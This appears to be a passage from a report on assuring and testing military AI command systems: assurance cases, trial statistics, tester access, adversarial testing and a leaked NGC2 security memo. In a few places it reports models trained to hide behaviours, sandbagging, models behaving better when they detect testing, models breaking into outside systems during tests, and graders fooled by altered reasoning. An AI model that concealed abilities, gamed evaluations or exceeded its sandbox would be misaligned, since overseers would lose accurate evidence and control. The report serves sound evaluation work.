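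Three more things must be shown about change over time. The first is that testers can tell a real shift in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. The second is that they can trace the shift to its source and judge whether it was a warranted response or drift. The third is that when someone corrects a mistake in the system's memory, the correction reaches everything that depends on it soon enough to matter.

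The remaining four requirements apply to teams of agents. Testers must re-establish for the team the confidence they had in its members, and explain any difference. They must also be able to observe and test the messages between agents, trace where failures start and how errors spread, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

To measure ordinary variation, testers run one task many times with the same version, tools and starting memory, and record every step. To check whether accumulated memory has changed the system's behavior since certification, they feed a sample of the live inputs to a frozen copy of the certified system and compare the results with the live system's. Any divergence beyond the ordinary variation points to the accumulated memory. Checking actions against rules is the most conventional of the methods. It can block a forbidden action whatever reasoning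 led to it, but it works only for the parts of a mission that someone can write down as rules.

Other methods are much less reliable. Reading thousands of recorded runs takes too long, so researchers use language models to grade them. In one study, altering an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%. An enemy who could influence that text could therefore influence the grade. Reported effects may also be noise. For seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, they were smaller than the variation between runs.

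Richard and colleagues ran no experiments and based their conclusions on comparing descriptions of methods with descriptions of systems. They read only public documents, so classified programmes may have closed some of the gaps, and experienced testers may do useful things that aren't in any manual. They chose their interviewees through personal relationships. They identify the assumption about human supervision but mostly leave fixing it to later research. They also exclude simpler AI, such as a frozen image classifier that keeps no memory. The older methods fit such a model far better because it does not pick its own sources or revise its goals.

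Within those limits the central argument is strong, because parts of it hardly need an experiment. If a system keeps a memory that affects its output, the system in service is not quite the one that testers examined. How much better or worse it has become would have to be measured, and the paper has no data on that.

### Turning a broad claim into a bounded one

Another scenario involves a naval task group in which an AI system maintains a shared map of ships from radar, aircraft, submarines' acoustic sensors and allied reports. The system queries whichever source it predicts will fill a gap, and carries the map from one watch to the next. Suppose the programme office claims, "The system keeps an accurate picture of ships in the area."

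No trial could settle that, because its terms are too vague. The area might be a harbour or half an ocean. An inaccurate picture might omit real ships, misplace them, or show ships that do not exist. "Keeps" might mean for an hour or for a six-month deployment. The table gives a version that a trial could settle, with figures invented for illustration.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 shows the watch officer where surface ships are, as an aid to planning and never as the sole basis for identifying a target |
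| Operating envelope | Ships longer than 50 metres, within 40 nautical miles of the flagship; no more than 150 of them; waves up to 4 metres; at least two radars and one aircraft reporting; no jamming; no more than 24 hours of accumulated memory |
| Error limit | The picture omits, or misplaces by over one nautical mile, at most 5% of real ships; at most 3% of the ships it shows do not exist |
| Confidence level | 95% for each limit, so a system that exceeded a limit would pass that part of the trial at most one time in twenty |
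| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or sooner if the model, its tools or a sensor feed changes |
| Owner | The task group's operations officer, by name, with authority to restrict the system or switch it off |

The operating envelope is the set of conditions and tasks within which the claim is meant to hold. This one excludes small boats, which may be exactly what the commander fears, but the omission is now in writing. The 24-hour memory limit is also a drawback, because the navy wanted a system that remembers across watches, and clearing the memory every day discards part of what it paid for. The alternative is to run trials with a week of accumulated memory and extend the claim to a week. The owner needs the authority to accept the risk or end it, not just to report a problem.

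To test the claim, the navy has to know where the ships really were. It can put position recorders on cooperating vessels. It can also withhold one radar from the system and afterwards compare that radar's picture with the system's. Withholding a source matters because the system itself identifies the gaps in its coverage. If it never checks the north, its picture will show no gap there. Testers should also record which sources the system consulted and whether each ship on the map was sighted or inferred. Richard and colleagues point out that an officer coming on watch may otherwise be unable to tell the system's guesses from its observations.

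The clearest disproof of the claim would be a test on a withheld radar in which the system misses 8% of ships inside the envelope, over enough checks to rule out chance. The owner would then have to restrict the system or withdraw it.

Other discoveries would remove the reason for believing the claim without showing that it is false. Every cooperating vessel in the trial may have been broadcasting its position, while the ships that matter at sea keep their transmitters off. The "true" positions may have come from a feed that the system had also read, so its output was checked against its own input. Or the logs may show that in service the system relies on an allied source that it hardly used during the trial. After any of these discoveries, the testers would have to repeat the trial.

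An average error rate can also hide a dangerous exception. The system might miss 2% of ships overall but 30% of those packed into a narrow strait. It would meet its overall error limit, but a commander entering the strait would be wrong to rely on it. The remedy is a separate limit for crowded water.

The condition about jamming is the weakest part of the claim, because the enemy controls whether jamming occurs. Makers of driverless cars use the same technique, but they can describe their envelope by weather, road type and speed. Richard and colleagues concede that a battlefield is hard to describe this way. If jamming begins and nobody notices, the crew will be operating outside the envelope. The claim therefore needs a second claim alongside it, that the ship can detect jamming, supported by its own evidence.

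### An American framework and the British rules

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a process for building such cases in the Pentagon. Most of the team works in the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Every system gets the same top-level claim, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. Developers first break this into smaller claims and decide what evidence each needs and how reviewers will accept or reject it. Then they assess the system, fix it and reassess it. After fielding it, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

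The framework is attractive mainly because it brings together offices that usually work apart. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a security team that looks for familiar software flaws but never checks whether a slightly altered image can fool the model, while a safety board approves the robot's mechanical parts, unaware that such an image could make the robot swerve. Both offices are satisfied, but nobody has examined the combined risk. A single case with one top-level claim makes this gap easier to spot. It can also save time, because several offices can use the same test report.

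The framework deliberately sets no acceptable error rate or level of risk and assigns no roles. The bounded claim about ships would fit within it, but unfortunately the vague one would too.

Britain has made much of this compulsory. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive usually cited as JSP 936, calls the operating envelope the "operational design domain". Projects must define this domain, test the AI across it, including at its edges, and show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside the domain. Once the system is in use, someone must keep checking that the real environment still lies within the domain. Projects must also set performance targets and meet them with confidence that matches the risk of failure.

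The directive gives no universal error limit either, but it suggests a benchmark. Where AI replaces people or older software, a project may be able to argue that the new risk is no greater than the old one. To make that argument, the task group would have to run the same trial with sailors who compile the picture in the traditional way. A 5% limit on missed ships looks reasonable if the sailors miss 7%, but reckless if they miss 1%.

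Who approves a project depends on its remaining ethical risk. The Ministry of Defence sends projects rated "critical" to its second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The organisation concerned decides on those rated "minor" or "moderate". Some AI may be too unpredictable, or too hard to trace back to its requirements, to assure adequately. Under the directive, "AI must not be adopted" if this presents too much risk.

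The rules require the same level of confidence in a vendor's AI as in AI that the ministry develops itself, and teams may have to build extra assurance capability of their own when a supplier's evidence falls short. But the directive only recommends that contract terms consider access to the data, algorithms and models. Lugo and Davis found much the same gap in the American guidance.

A project that cannot meet a requirement may tailor it after assessing the added risk. The covering note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Each major organisation in the ministry has now appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. In *AI and Defence*, the lawyer Tom Whittaker describes a handbook published by the Defence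 AI Centre, with templates for recording the purpose, performance and risks of a model and of the system around it.

Outsiders still can't see how the ministry applies all this. The second part of the directive, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to the AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*. The ministry promised to review the first part at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026, but it does not appear to have published a revised edition.

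### Whether the case is only paperwork

A sceptic will say that assurance cases justify decisions instead of informing them. The military has often signed the contract and announced a fielding date before anyone writes the case. The writer's job is to obtain approval, and a competent writer can produce a plausible argument for almost anything.

Assuming that a system is safe while preparing its assurance case has had fatal results. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, which is an assurance case about physical harm. The people who prepared it should have looked for reasons to doubt that the aircraft was safe, but Charles Haddon-Cave's independent review concluded in 2009 that they had widely assumed it was safe after decades of flying, and they documented that belief.

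Such documents have since become much easier to write, so a reviewer can no longer treat length and fluency as signs of careful thought. NOVA's *Statement of AI Ethics Assurance* (2026), a supplier's declaration under the British directive, covers an agentic platform for defence training. According to a notice at the top, the platform helped to produce the statement. A named person reviewed and signed it, and there is no public sign that the ministry has relied on it.

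The objection also applies to the framework from Kapusta and colleagues. They define an "assured" system as one whose stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. They tell developers to repeat the second phase until stakeholders accept the case. Each round is meant to improve the system, but the process has no step at which somebody ends the project, so determined developers could keep going until their reviewers give in.

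The objection is right about broad claims. A case for "an accurate picture of ships" cannot fail, because nothing counts against it. A bounded claim is harder to adjust to fit the results. Once the navy has written down 5% and the withheld radar shows 8%, the case's author must either admit failure or change the limit, and a reviewer can find that change. This works only if, before the trial, the navy fixes the limit and the evidence that would defeat the claim. Kapusta and colleagues rightly have developers define claims and evidence before the assessments that will support the case.

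The case for trusting the system also needs a reader who wants to find its flaws and whose career does not depend on the fielding date. The Ministry of Defence provides for a separate team to verify a model on data that its developers have not used. Outside help is harder to find. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports that a range of factors limit both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand for them.

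A programme can still game a bounded claim by shrinking the operating envelope until the system passes. This is not dishonest as long as the envelope is stated with the claim. If the system passes only in open ocean and the task group is heading for a strait, the case is sound and the commander knows to use something else. The claim becomes misleading when a briefing slide describes the system as "assured" without stating where.

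## Measuring performance without seeing inside the model

After an army sets an error limit and an operating envelope, it has to test whether the software stays within the limit. How much it can learn depends on what the vendor lets testers see and how many separate cases they can collect. A good contract can improve access, but the number of cases is still limited by, for example, how many missile launchers there are to photograph.

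### Three levels of access

Outside testers of leading AI models have mostly had black-box access: they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but see nothing in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full account of what such testing misses. It compares black-box access with white-box access to the model's weights and internal calculations, and with "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code and the developer's own test results. The table adapts these categories to command software.

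| What testers can see | What they can learn | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | How often the system errs on the cases they try, and whether a change to the input changes the answer | Why it errs, which component is at fault, and how it handles kinds of input that nobody tried |
| Also logs, confidence scores and intermediate steps | Which stage failed, whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy, and how many false alarms a more sensitive setting would cost | Whether the model trained on the test images, and which small alterations would fool it most easily |
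| Also weights and training records | Which inputs exploit the model's weaknesses, and which terrain or weather its training left out | A complete list of its failures |

Black-box tests can show that cloud cover affects how often the vision model mislabels tractors as missile launchers, but not whether the fault lies in the model or in a filter the vendor added after it. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

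Testers can learn much more from a model's confidence scores than from the boxes it draws, because it draws the same yellow box whether its confidence is 51% or 99%. With the scores, they can check whether the model is right nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence, and work out what would happen if the army lowered the threshold for drawing a box. Logs show whether an image arrived damaged or an agent consulted an old database. A language model's explanation of its own answer is weaker evidence, because it often does not match how the model reached that answer.

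With the weights, testers can calculate how each pixel affects the model's error and then alter the pixels in the direction that increases it most. Otherwise, they must search by trial and error, or build the altered image on a different model and hope that it also fools this one. Casper and colleagues describe an interface that would allow tests that use the weights by running the testers' analyses on the vendor's servers, without letting them copy the model.

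The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) makes programme managers responsible for giving operational testers the training data and the model's technical specifications. But the manual does not yet apply to generative AI, which includes the language models now in command software. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes systems in which testers have less than black-box access, because the government cannot query the model separately and sees only what the whole platform does.

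A buyer should list the specific kinds of access it wants, because the usual labels are ambiguous. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), "grey-box" access means logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for things like the model's probabilities for each word and a limited ability to retrain the model. A vendor could therefore fulfil a contract for "grey-box access" by providing only one of these sets. Access beyond the black box is still rare and depends on the developer's goodwill, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), although American and British government institutes have obtained it for some tests before release.

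### What deeper access has achieved

Newer experiments complicate the case for white-box access. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a particular country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator tried to identify the behaviour with various tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation and in 58.0% using the best tool, which required no access to the model's internals. That tool used a helper model to write many varied text fragments for the target to continue. Tools that read or adjusted the internals helped with some models but did little for others, and one meant to make the target more honest cut success to 22.3%.

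The experiment concerned planted behaviours in language models, not error rates in a vision system. Part of the trouble was that the investigator made poor use of good evidence, which a skilled human might not do. But human experts have struggled too. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities. It classified one correctly, and two after it was allowed to retrain them.

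*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the necessary minimum, arguing that its results show how the system really behaves. This is compatible with most of what Casper and colleagues argue. Access to the model's weights adds little when an army only wants to measure an error rate. The army needs deeper access to find the cause of an error, to learn whether the test images were new to the model, and to anticipate an enemy looking for weaknesses.

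### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose testers want to show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. They run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

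One failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials, and two raise it to about 6,300. Testers have to choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 3,000, see one failure and continue to 4,740, they give the system a second chance to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

Vendors can fairly object that the shortest version of this test is harsh. A system that fails once in 2,000 uses is twice as reliable as the army requires, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. A longer test that tolerates a few failures is less likely to reject a good system, but it costs more.

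The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. In a hypothetical military version, suppose that snow appears in one in 1,000 test images but in four in five images from where the army will fight. Two vision models perform identically except in snow, where one errs 50 percentage points more often, so their error rates in the field will differ by 40 points. Yet 150 randomly chosen test images have an 86% chance of containing no snow, in which case both models get the same score. Any field error rate that the testers then predict from that score will be wrong by at least 20 points on average across the two models.

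By the same arithmetic, the testers would need about 3,000 random images to have a 95% chance of including at least one snowy image. Testers who think of snow can film some, so Srivastava's proofs matter more for conditions that nobody has thought of or that only an attacker knows about. In such cases, testers can learn very little about the danger from a good black-box score, however carefully they work.

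### Why 3,000 images may count as 144

The calculation so far assumed that the trials were independent, but images seldom are. A drone that circles one farmyard produces hundreds of pictures of the same tractor in the same light. If the model gets one wrong, it will probably get many of the others wrong too.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of images by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of images per scene and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a scene. A correlation of 0 means the results are unrelated, and 1 means the model gets every image in a scene right or every one wrong. With 3,000 images from 30 scenes (100 per scene) and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.2, or 20.8, so the images are equivalent to about 144 independent ones. If the model makes no errors on them, the testers can claim a failure rate below roughly 2%, rather than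 the 0.1% they may have assumed.

Adding more images of the same scenes helps little. With 1,000 images of each of the 30 scenes, the test set has 30,000 images but is only as informative as 149 independent ones. The testers need images of new places, days and vehicles, which cost far more to collect than extra images of the same scenes.

The correction can change the conclusion drawn from a test. The vision model found 940 launchers in 1,000 clips, which seemed to support the army's claim that it finds nine in ten. If the clips are independent, the 95% lower limit on its success rate is about 93%, which is high enough. If they come from ten flights of 100 clips each, with the same correlation of 0.2, they count as about 48 independent clips, and the lower limit drops to about 88%, too low to support the claim.

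Testers also need to estimate the correlation. They cannot do this from a test without failures, since every result is the same. They can instead use earlier trials, or the confidence scores, which vary from image to image even when the final answers do not.

### Rare targets and false alarms

A detector can have excellent scores and still be wrong most times it raises an alarm. Suppose it finds 95% of targets and raises a false alarm on 5% of other objects, and that one object in 100 is a target. The table shows the results for 10,000 objects.

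| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other objects | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct. Testers call this share precision, and they call the share of targets found sensitivity or recall. The detector is working normally, but tractors, lorries and sheds outnumber launchers so heavily that a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

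Overall accuracy is misleading when the objects to be found are rare. This detector classifies 95% of objects correctly, but one that never raised an alarm would score 99% and find nothing. The Department of Defense guidebook makes the same point with a model that always predicts that no terrorist attack is imminent.

For nine in ten alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Showing that it had would take a test on around 3,000 independent images of harmless objects with no false alarms. The army also has to decide how many missed launchers it would accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. This choice is easy to miss in popular summary scores, which give precision and recall equal weight. Finding out whether analysts catch the false alarms requires separate tests with people.

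### Long chains of steps

Small error rates also accumulate when software works through a series of steps. An agentic system might query a database, read a report, update a map, choose a unit and draft an order, with many smaller steps between. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and any failure spoils the result, the whole task succeeds 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). To reach 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

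The calculation treats the steps as independent, but real chains can do better or worse because a later step may catch an earlier mistake or compound it. Testers should therefore run the whole chain as well as each step. Fifty-nine successful runs in a row would support a success rate of at least 95%. The logs of any failed run would show where it went wrong.

### Why vendors' own scores mislead

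A vendor can report a test score accurately and still overstate how well the model will perform in the field. If half the objects in the test set are targets, 95% of the alarms from the detector described above will be correct, compared with 16% in the field. Test images may come from the same flights as the training images and so closely resemble them. Engineers may also have chosen the alarm threshold after looking at the test results, or reported the best of several runs.

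Charnock and colleagues argue that lasting access to a fixed version of a model protects against this last problem, because it lets outsiders repeat the vendor's test. But outsiders often lack the time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before its release, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. With only a week, testers usually have to use existing tests rather than design new ones around the customer's needs.

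### Building test data the vendor has not seen

The remedy is test data that the vendor never sees. The Department of Defense manual distinguishes this independent test data from three other kinds. Developers use training data to teach the model, validation data to tune it, and ordinary test data, which they share with the government, to check the finished product. The independent test data must share no items with the other three, and testers must keep it from the developers. It should represent real operations, include some faulty inputs, and cover both familiar conditions and ones absent from training.

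Testers can build such a set by first listing the terrain, weather, sensors and objects in the operating envelope. They then film new scenes, ideally with vehicles they have placed themselves, so that they know what is there. Where they cannot know, two people should label each image without seeing the model's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. The labels have to be extremely accurate. If one in 200 is wrong, testers cannot use the set to show that a model errs less than once in 1,000, because the wrong labels would outnumber the model's errors.

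When testers give some of their footage to the vendor and keep the rest, they should divide it by scene rather than by image. Otherwise one frame of a tractor may end up in training and the next in the test. They should also search the training records for duplicates.

Test data is hardest to keep secret when the vendor runs the model, because every test image goes to the vendor's servers. The army can run the test on a copy of the model inside its own network, or rely on a contract term that forbids the vendor from keeping or studying the inputs. Even a secret test set becomes less useful with repeated testing. If the vendor learns after each round that its model failed on snowy forests, it will train on them, and the score will rise faster than the model's general ability. Testers can give the vendor examples from one part of the set and hold the rest in reserve. The manual also expects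 the independent set to grow over time.

### Jamming, deception and unfamiliar ground

Unlike most test sites, a battlefield has an enemy trying to make the system fail. To simulate enemy interference such as jamming, an army can cut off the data feeds one at a time, then delay them, then insert false positions. At each stage, testers record how far the error rate rises and whether the system warns its users. A system that loses accuracy gradually and warns its users is much safer than one that still reports high confidence as its map becomes inaccurate.

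To test whether the model can be deceived, a team playing the enemy can use decoys, camouflage and altered images. The manual requires tests of "evasion" (attempts to fool the model) and of poisoned data. The 3/*n* rule does not apply here because it holds only when the test cases resemble a random sample of future cases, and an enemy that finds a decoy that works will keep using it. Testers should report which tricks succeeded and how much effort and knowledge each one took. If the team finds none that work, that is only weak evidence that the model resists deception, unless the team was skilled and had access to the weights.

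To measure performance on unfamiliar terrain, testers can withhold an entire region from the training data. A model trained only on desert and farmland might then be tested on Baltic forest.

The guidebook describes metamorphic testing, which can check software without a known correct answer. Testers change an input in a way whose effect on the output they can predict. If they shift a picture by a few pixels, the label should stay the same. If they move a target farther from every gun, the software should not propose a shorter shell flight. This is useful for testing recommendations, because experts may disagree about the best answer but can still recognise an absurd change.

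Testing every combination of conditions soon requires too many trials. Three levels of jamming, four kinds of terrain, and day and night make 24 combinations. Testing each to a 5% failure limit takes at least 59 trials without a failure, or 1,416 in all. Twelve well-chosen combinations would cover every pair of conditions and halve the work, but could miss failures that occur only when three particular conditions coincide, such as heavy jamming in a forest at night.

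Recent language models often recognise that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that a test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence. Testing can also do harm. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the test range to the internet.

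### Why a model change voids earlier results

Three thousand failure-free trials of version 4.2 are evidence only about that version. According to the guidebook, nobody can generally predict how much retraining will change a model's performance, or in what way, so the count starts again at zero for a retrained version 4.3. The same can apply when engineers compress the model to run on a vehicle's computer, install a new camera or change the alarm threshold, even without retraining.

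Testers can still use earlier results to narrow their search, by running the old and new versions on the same images and examining only the cases where the answers differ. Suppose an update corrects 30 errors in 3,000 images and introduces ten new ones. The overall score improves, but if all ten new errors involve launchers under snow, an army in Norway should keep the old version. The comparison takes hours once the test set exists. It is a good way to reject a bad update, but it cannot by itself establish a very low failure rate, particularly if the vendor has learned from earlier rounds of testing.

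The army also has to detect when a model has changed. If the vendor hosts the model, testers can submit the same inputs every day and compare the answers. Comparing confidence scores makes this check far more sensitive, because the scores may shift before any label changes. Language models give slightly different answers each time, so testers first need to measure the normal variation. For similar reasons, the guidebook recommends keeping diagnostic equipment in the fielded system, despite the extra weight, power and cooling. Changes are even harder to detect in a system that keeps a memory, because it can change without an update, which violates one of the eight assumptions behind ordinary tests.

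### When simulation and pooled data reduce the burden

Few armies can film thousands of unrelated scenes for every version of every model. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that testers can need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. The usual reply is that simulation and shared results can supply the rest. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) says that simulation can substitute for open-air tests and help planners get the most from the live tests they run.

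Simulation can measure a tool's performance when the failures under study depend on things the simulator reproduces well. Lost messages, late reports and a map crowded with tracks are easy to simulate, so an army can put a planning tool through thousands of such situations overnight. It can also simulate jamming that would be unsafe or illegal near a civilian airport.

Simulated images are less reliable. A vision model may depend on details of texture or shadow that the simulator omits, and according to the guidebook, developers and operators usually don't know beforehand which details matter. Testers should therefore recreate some real scenes in the simulator, run the model on both versions and compare the errors. If the model fails three times in 1,000 on real images and once in 1,000 on simulated ones, testing it on a million simulated images will make the estimate more precise, but it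 will still be about a third of the real failure rate.

Three exercises with 1,000 clean, independent trials each can be pooled into 3,000 trials, provided that all three used the same version and settings, counted failures in the same way and stayed within the operating envelope. If the vendor updated the model between the second exercise and the third, the army has 2,000 trials of one version and 1,000 of another. Allies that use the same product could divide the work, if their licences let them share results.

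Logs from everyday use can supply further data on false alarms, since each yellow box an analyst rejects is probably one. When the model misses a launcher, the analyst has no box to reject, so the logs contain almost no information about misses unless someone re-examines a random sample of the footage in which the model found nothing.

If these methods still leave too few cases, the army has to make a more modest claim. With 150 unrelated scenes and no failures, it can say that the model fails less than about 2% of the time in scenes of that kind.

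## Finding and fixing security flaws in a prototype

A command system can meet its error limits and still be dangerous, because an intruder may be able to read its data or move the symbols on its map. Performance tests rarely reveal such vulnerabilities. One of the few public examples of an army finding them in its command software involves an early prototype of NGC2, and it became public only because someone leaked the results.

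### Seven weeks from contract to warning

The Army announced Anduril's prototype contract, worth about $100 million, on 18 July 2025. Six other companies joined the work (Minadeo, *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype*, 2025). The team had a head start because Anduril had already tried out its networking software with the Army that March.

Seven weeks later, on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli signed a memo about the prototype. Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer (CIO). He was also the prototype's authorising official, so he had to judge whether the Army could accept the risk of running it. He wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk", given the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting access undetected.

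Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* first made the memo public, after Breaking Defense obtained a copy. It appeared on 1 October, according to Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*. Two days later Reuters, which had also seen the memo, reported its numbers and credited Breaking Defense with the original story. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk,’ U.S. army memo* (2025) is a copy of the Reuters report. Much of the other coverage repeats the Breaking Defense and Reuters articles, so it doesn't independently confirm them. But the Army and Anduril both treated the memo as genuine in their responses.

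### What Chiulli found

Anyone with a valid login to the prototype could open every application and all the data, whatever their security clearance or job. A supply clerk could have read intelligence about an enemy headquarters. Secure systems normally give each person access only to what their work requires. This limits both the damage a disloyal or careless user can do and what an enemy gains by capturing a logged-in tablet.

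The system also kept no log of what users did. Without logs, investigators cannot establish whether anyone broke in or misused the system, or what an intruder read. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, adding that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

Chiulli's other main concern was third-party applications, which ran on the platform although the Army had not assessed their security. One contained 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code. Three more, still under review, each had over 200 vulnerabilities to assess. These higher counts are not necessarily more alarming than the 25 already rated high-severity, because scanning tools flag anything that resembles a known kind of mistake, and many of these findings prove harmless.

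These problems made one another worse. A flaw in an application could give an attacker a way in, the open access rules would then let the attacker reach everything else, and the missing logs would leave no record of what happened. The Army could have reduced the danger considerably by fixing any one of them.

Chiulli also criticised how the Army was running the project, a problem that vendor software updates could not fix. He described an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight or a process for adding them.

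### The replies, and the evidence for repairs

Anduril told Reuters that the team had already addressed the concerns in the normal course of development, and called the memo "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program." The memo probably was out of date by October, since the division had received new artillery software within about ten days of it. But an update also brings in code that nobody has scanned, so the newer version was not necessarily safer.

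A Palantir spokesperson said that no vulnerabilities had been found in Palantir's own platform. This is consistent with the memo, whose published vulnerability counts are for third-party applications. The spokesperson's statement does not address the access rules or the missing logs, which depend on how the companies set up the whole system. Whether vulnerabilities are found also depends on how thorough the testing is. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* concluded that the Pentagon probably knows about only a small share of the vulnerabilities in its weapon systems, because its testing is limited.

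Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, gave the most specific explanation. According to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, he said that "we turned on all of the features that Lattice already had", which the initial prototype had not used. He accused the leakers of knowing this. His account is plausible for access control and logging, which commercial platforms often include as settings, but it can't explain how anyone fixed flaws in other companies' code.

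Leonel Garciga, then the Army's CIO and Chiulli's supervisor, presented the memo as part of a process that had helped the programme office and the vendor to sort the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place". The headline of Collins's article turned this into "Immediately Resolves", which is a stronger claim, because a mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit or limits the damage, but the flaw itself may remain in the code. *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a second-hand summary by Particle.news, attributes to Garciga the statement that the team had resolved most problems within days or weeks but that one application still needed work.

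Restricting access properly requires labeling data as well as changing settings. In mid-October 2025 Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for communications and networks, said the Army still wanted to achieve "attribute-based access control", in which software compares a user's clearance, unit and role with labels on each piece of data before showing it. Rey was still asking how to attach those labels, according to GovCIO's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. His remarks covered Army data generally, so the prototype may have had simpler restrictions by then.

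| Finding in September 2025 | Claimed repair | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any user could reach all data | Luckey: the team turned on existing features | No published test of who can now reach what |
| The system did not log users' actions | Luckey: the same | Indirect: by August 2026, monitoring tools could detect an application behaving oddly, but that does not establish that the system records what users do |
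| Applications ran without an Army security assessment | Army officials: every application now goes through scans and reviews before entry | Officials' statements to Axios |
| One application had 25 high-severity flaws | Garciga: mitigations are in place | No published retest |
| Three applications had over 200 findings each | Garciga: the Army helped to sort them | No published count of how many were real or how many remain |

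The Army has good reason not to publish a list of open flaws, because the list would help an enemy. It could still say how many of the 25 it had fixed, or let an independent office confirm the repairs without describing them.

### From a memo to a procedure

The case suggests that any army receiving a similar prototype should first list every person, device and application that can log in, record what each can read or change, and compare this with what its job requires. Applications belong on the list because a program for planning supply convoys may have wider permissions than any of its users. Testers should then check that the recorded permissions are accurate, for example by logging in as a supply clerk and trying to open the target list.

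Testers should switch on logging before they scan any code, because nobody can reconstruct activity that the system did not record. The logs should show who opened, changed or copied what, and should be stored where neither users nor application vendors can alter them. Testers can check the logging by performing a forbidden action and seeing whether it appears in the log.

Code scanning requires several tools. Some read the source code and flag suspicious patterns, such as a password written into the program. Others attack the running application with malformed inputs. If the vendor has withheld the source code, testers have to attack the running application and use tools that analyse the compiled program, whose results are harder to interpret.

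Most applications also contain components that their makers did not write. With a list of these, known as a software bill of materials, an army can identify which applications are at risk when someone discovers a flaw in a shared component. For instance, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to keep logs, became public in December 2021. An attacker could take over a program by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Organisations without component lists had to search their systems one by one to find out whether they used Log4j.

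The next job is to rank the flaws. Suppose a scanner finds two in the convoy planner. It gives a high-severity rating to an outdated image-processing component that only an administrator at a locked terminal can reach. It gives a medium rating to a missing check that lets any logged-in user alter a convoy's position. The army should fix the missing check first, because thousands of people could exploit it and a false position would spread to every application that uses the shared map. Scanners usually have little data on who can reach a flaw or what depends on the application, so testers have to supply this from their map of access.

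The vendor can repair the flawed code. Meanwhile, the army can block the route to the flaw, reduce the application's permissions or remove the application. Blocking the route is often fastest, but the danger returns if somebody reopens it. After the repair, someone other than the vendor should repeat the original attack, try variations on it and check that the application still works.

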